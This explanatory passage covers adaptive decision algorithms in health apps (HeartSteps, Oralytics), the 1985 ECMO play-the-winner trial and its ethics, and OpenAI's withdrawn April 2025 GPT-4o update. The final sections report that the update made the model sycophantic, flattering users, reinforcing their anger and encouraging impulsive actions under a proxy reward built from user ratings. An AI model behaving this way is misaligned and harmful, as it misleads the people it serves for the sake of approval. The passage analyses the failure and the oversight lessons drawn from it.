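The full trial had 91 participants. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Did we personalize?* that the algorithm kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 20% and 80%. Among the 63 participants with enough usable data, they found 17 for whom the algorithm's forecasts consistently favoured sending suggestions and one for whom the forecasts consistently favoured not sending them.

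Random choices can produce such patterns even if suggestions have no effect. To check this, Ghosh and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that suggestions made no difference. About 20% of the simulated trials had more than 18 consistent patterns in total, but none had 17 or more in favour of sending. When they tested the 18 participants individually, 13 of the patterns were unlikely to be due to chance.

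This is good evidence that the algorithm learned something true about its users, but weaker evidence for the value of personalisation, because sending everybody frequent suggestions might have served those 17 people just as well. The trial had no group given suggestions by a greedy or optimistic rule, so it cannot show whether posterior sampling was the best choice.

The reward was also uncertain. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, cite evidence that people's feelings about exercise better predict whether they will keep it up than short bursts of activity do. The HeartSteps team therefore plans to use those feelings as the outcome in a later version. An algorithm could have had very low regret measured in steps and still have been a poor guide to what would keep people active.

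Evidence from similar apps does not settle whether adaptive prompts increase activity overall. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* pooled four randomised trials and found an average gain of 534 steps a day (95% confidence interval −79 to 1,147). The results of the individual trials ranged from 202 fewer steps to 1,327 more.

### Tooth brushing and a charge for too many prompts

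Oralytics used posterior sampling to decide when to send prompts about tooth brushing. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors. Over 70 days, the algorithm made two decisions a day for each person, shortly before their usual brushing times. It updated its posterior once a week using everyone's pooled data.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain how they built the reward. They started with the number of seconds of brushing, subtracted any time when the person pressed too hard and capped the result at 180 so that the algorithm would not encourage excessive brushing. They then subtracted a charge whenever the algorithm sent a prompt to somebody who had recently received too many:

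- ξ₁ if the person's recent brushing averaged more than 111 seconds and they had received prompts more than about 50% of the time
- a further ξ₂ if they had received prompts more than about 80% of the time.

A person who brushed for an average of 115 seconds and had received prompts 60% of the time would trigger the first penalty. Someone who averaged 60 seconds would trigger no penalty until they had received prompts more than 80% of the time. The designers expected good brushers to become annoyed sooner.

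The penalty was the same for a person who liked the prompts and a person who hated them. The designers used it to protect later brushing, since they judged the algorithm by total brushing quality and treated annoyance as a reason people stop responding. HeartSteps similarly counted burden as a loss of future steps. If a person disliked the messages but kept walking or brushing, neither reward would reflect that displeasure.

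### What Oralytics found

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, analysed 72 participants, because an engineering fault had spoiled the data of the other seven. Like Ghosh and colleagues, they compared the algorithm's conclusions with simulations in which prompts had no effect. They looked at 16 types of situation, including these:

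| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, about 28 seconds of brushing, prompts 20% of the time, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning, about 100 seconds of brushing, prompts 45% of the time, app opened the day before | A prompt does not help | Probably real |
| Morning, about 28 seconds of brushing, prompts 45% of the time, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

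They also used simulations to test pooling everyone's data, which gave an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing per session, compared with 69.4 when the algorithm learned about each person separately. The difference is tiny, but it shows how little an algorithm can learn about one person from 140 decisions.

The trial gave everyone the app, so it had no control group to show whether Oralytics as a whole improved brushing. The app's decisions were randomised, so researchers can still compare moments when it sent a prompt with similar moments when it did not. Veeva's trial registry page describes a 19-week follow-up trial whose control group receives ordinary instruction and feedback without the personalised coaching.

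Several of the practical problems arose outside the decision rule. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* how staff noticed early in the trial that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had sent blank schedules to some people's phones. The algorithm later crashed twice, and the app used a schedule it had already stored. In a similar trial of an app to reduce cannabis use, a mix-up over who was still enrolled caused one participant to get the decision meant for another. Staff in both trials also checked for an unreasonable number of prompts and for probabilities outside the limits, but never found either.

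### The 1985 trial of heart-lung support

In these app trials, a bad choice meant an unwanted message or a missed reminder. An earlier trial used an adaptive rule where a bad choice could mean death. In 1985, doctors at the University of Michigan compared extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body, with conventional treatment for newborns whose lungs were failing.

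They used a randomised play-the-winner rule rather than posterior sampling. In its standard form, an urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw decides which treatment the next patient receives. The researchers then add a ball for that treatment if it succeeds, or for the other treatment if it fails. The rule needs no prior or model of the patients, but like posterior sampling it shifts new patients towards whatever has worked so far.

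According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, 11 babies received ECMO and all of them survived. One baby received conventional treatment and died.

The rule can produce such a lopsided allocation fairly often. Suppose every baby on ECMO survives and every baby on conventional treatment dies. Each result then adds a ball for ECMO, so the chance of conventional treatment is 1/2 for the first baby, 1/3 for the second and 1/13 for the twelfth. In 32% of such trials, at most one of the twelve babies would receive conventional treatment.

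The evidence was hard to interpret because so much depended on one baby, who might have been sicker than the others. If the treatments were equally good and the researchers had fixed the 11-to-1 split in advance, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that the only baby to die was the one in the smaller group. Even this calculation is open to dispute with an adaptive rule, because earlier outcomes affect who receives which treatment.

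A second trial followed at Boston Children's Hospital in 1989. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that 28 of 29 babies on ECMO survived, compared with 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. Later accounts differ on its design. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes it as fixed randomisation, while *Pediatric ECMO Research* describes both trials as adaptive and says they were controversial for how they allocated treatment and obtained consent. The numbers fit an adaptive design better, since assigning 39 babies by fair coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

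A later review of four trials in newborns found that 77% of those on ECMO survived to leave hospital, compared with 44% of those on conventional treatment. The adaptive rule had therefore favoured the better treatment in 1985, though this does not show that one baby in the control group was enough to establish which treatment was better.

### The ethical argument over adaptive allocation

The ethical case for adaptive allocation is that people in a trial are also patients. At the survival rates in that review, one more baby survives for about every three given ECMO instead of conventional treatment. A doctor with good reason to think one treatment is better may find it hard to justify choosing the next baby's treatment by coin toss.

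The main objection is that an uneven split produces weaker evidence, which can harm patients outside the trial. If outcomes vary equally under both treatments, a comparison of 11 patients with one has a standard error 1.8 times as large as a comparison of six with six. An 11-to-1 trial would need about 39 patients to match the precision of an evenly split trial with 12. If doctors don't trust the result, later patients may wait longer for a better treatment, or researchers may have to run another trial in which more people receive the worse one.

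*The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* summarises the debate that followed, in which the statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin argued that adaptive allocation might have little advantage over a fixed ratio unless the new treatment is much better than the standard one. If success rates are 60% and 65%, moving 20 patients to the better treatment produces one more success on average. With rates of 44% and 77%, it produces between six and seven more. But a difference that large also becomes clear quickly in a fixed-ratio trial, which can then stop early.

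Donald Berry, another statistician, rejected their conclusion, and others replied too. In *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) published a response that three of them had written to Korn and Freidlin's 2011 article. They say the method is still controversial.

One practical answer to the ECMO problem is a burn-in period, in which researchers allocate patients without adapting to results until they have some evidence on each treatment. A later trial of the drug fluoxetine combined a burn-in period with the play-the-winner rule, although researchers made little use of adaptive allocation for about 20 years after the ECMO trials. Like the probability limits in HeartSteps, a burn-in period makes the evidence more reliable at some loss to current participants. That loss is easier to defend for a walking suggestion than for a treatment that could save a baby's life.

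### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release the next day and began to reverse it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

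Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave a small number of users the new model and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing one. The users seemed to like the new model. Most of the automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI released the model despite these warnings because the test results were favourable, and later called this "the wrong call".

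A larger A/B test and a lower confidence bound on the ratings both address only sampling error, so neither would have solved the problem. To act pessimistically about what users wanted, OpenAI would have needed to take seriously the hypothesis that people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. The testers' unease was some evidence for this hypothesis, but it did not come with a number that the company could weigh against the A/B results.

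OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test specifically for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

This episode shows what can happen when a developer trusts a proxy reward, but it does not test optimism, posterior sampling or any other exploration rule. The account comes from the company itself, which published no figures for the ratings or the number of people harmed, and did not separate the effect of the new reward signal from that of the other changes. The pattern resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in the laboratory, but here nobody had a second, more trustworthy score that could show when the true reward began to fall.

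### Who knew, who paid and who could stop it

The ECMO trial had the least value uncertainty, because almost everyone wants a newborn to survive. Its doctors were mainly uncertain about what the treatment would do. The app designers knew that their participants had volunteered for a programme to improve their health, but had to guess how much interruption each person would accept. OpenAI was trying to choose one default personality for about 500 million weekly users, and said that no single default could suit them all.

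| System | What it measured | Who bore the cost of a bad choice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps and Oralytics | Steps or brushing, less an estimated burden | Volunteers who received unhelpful prompts or missed useful ones | Participants, by ignoring the prompts or leaving; research staff |
| 1985 ECMO trial | Survival | Babies who received the worse treatment | Doctors and researchers, but not the babies |
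| GPT-4o update | Several reward signals, including users' ratings | ChatGPT's users, and possibly people affected by what they did | OpenAI, by restoring the earlier model |

Being able to stop a system helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. OpenAI monitored the model for about two days after the full release before concluding that it was not working as intended, and the rollback took about another day. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little reason to suspect that the chatbot's advice had changed. Restoring the old model stopped further bad advice but could not undo any impulsive decision that somebody had already acted on.
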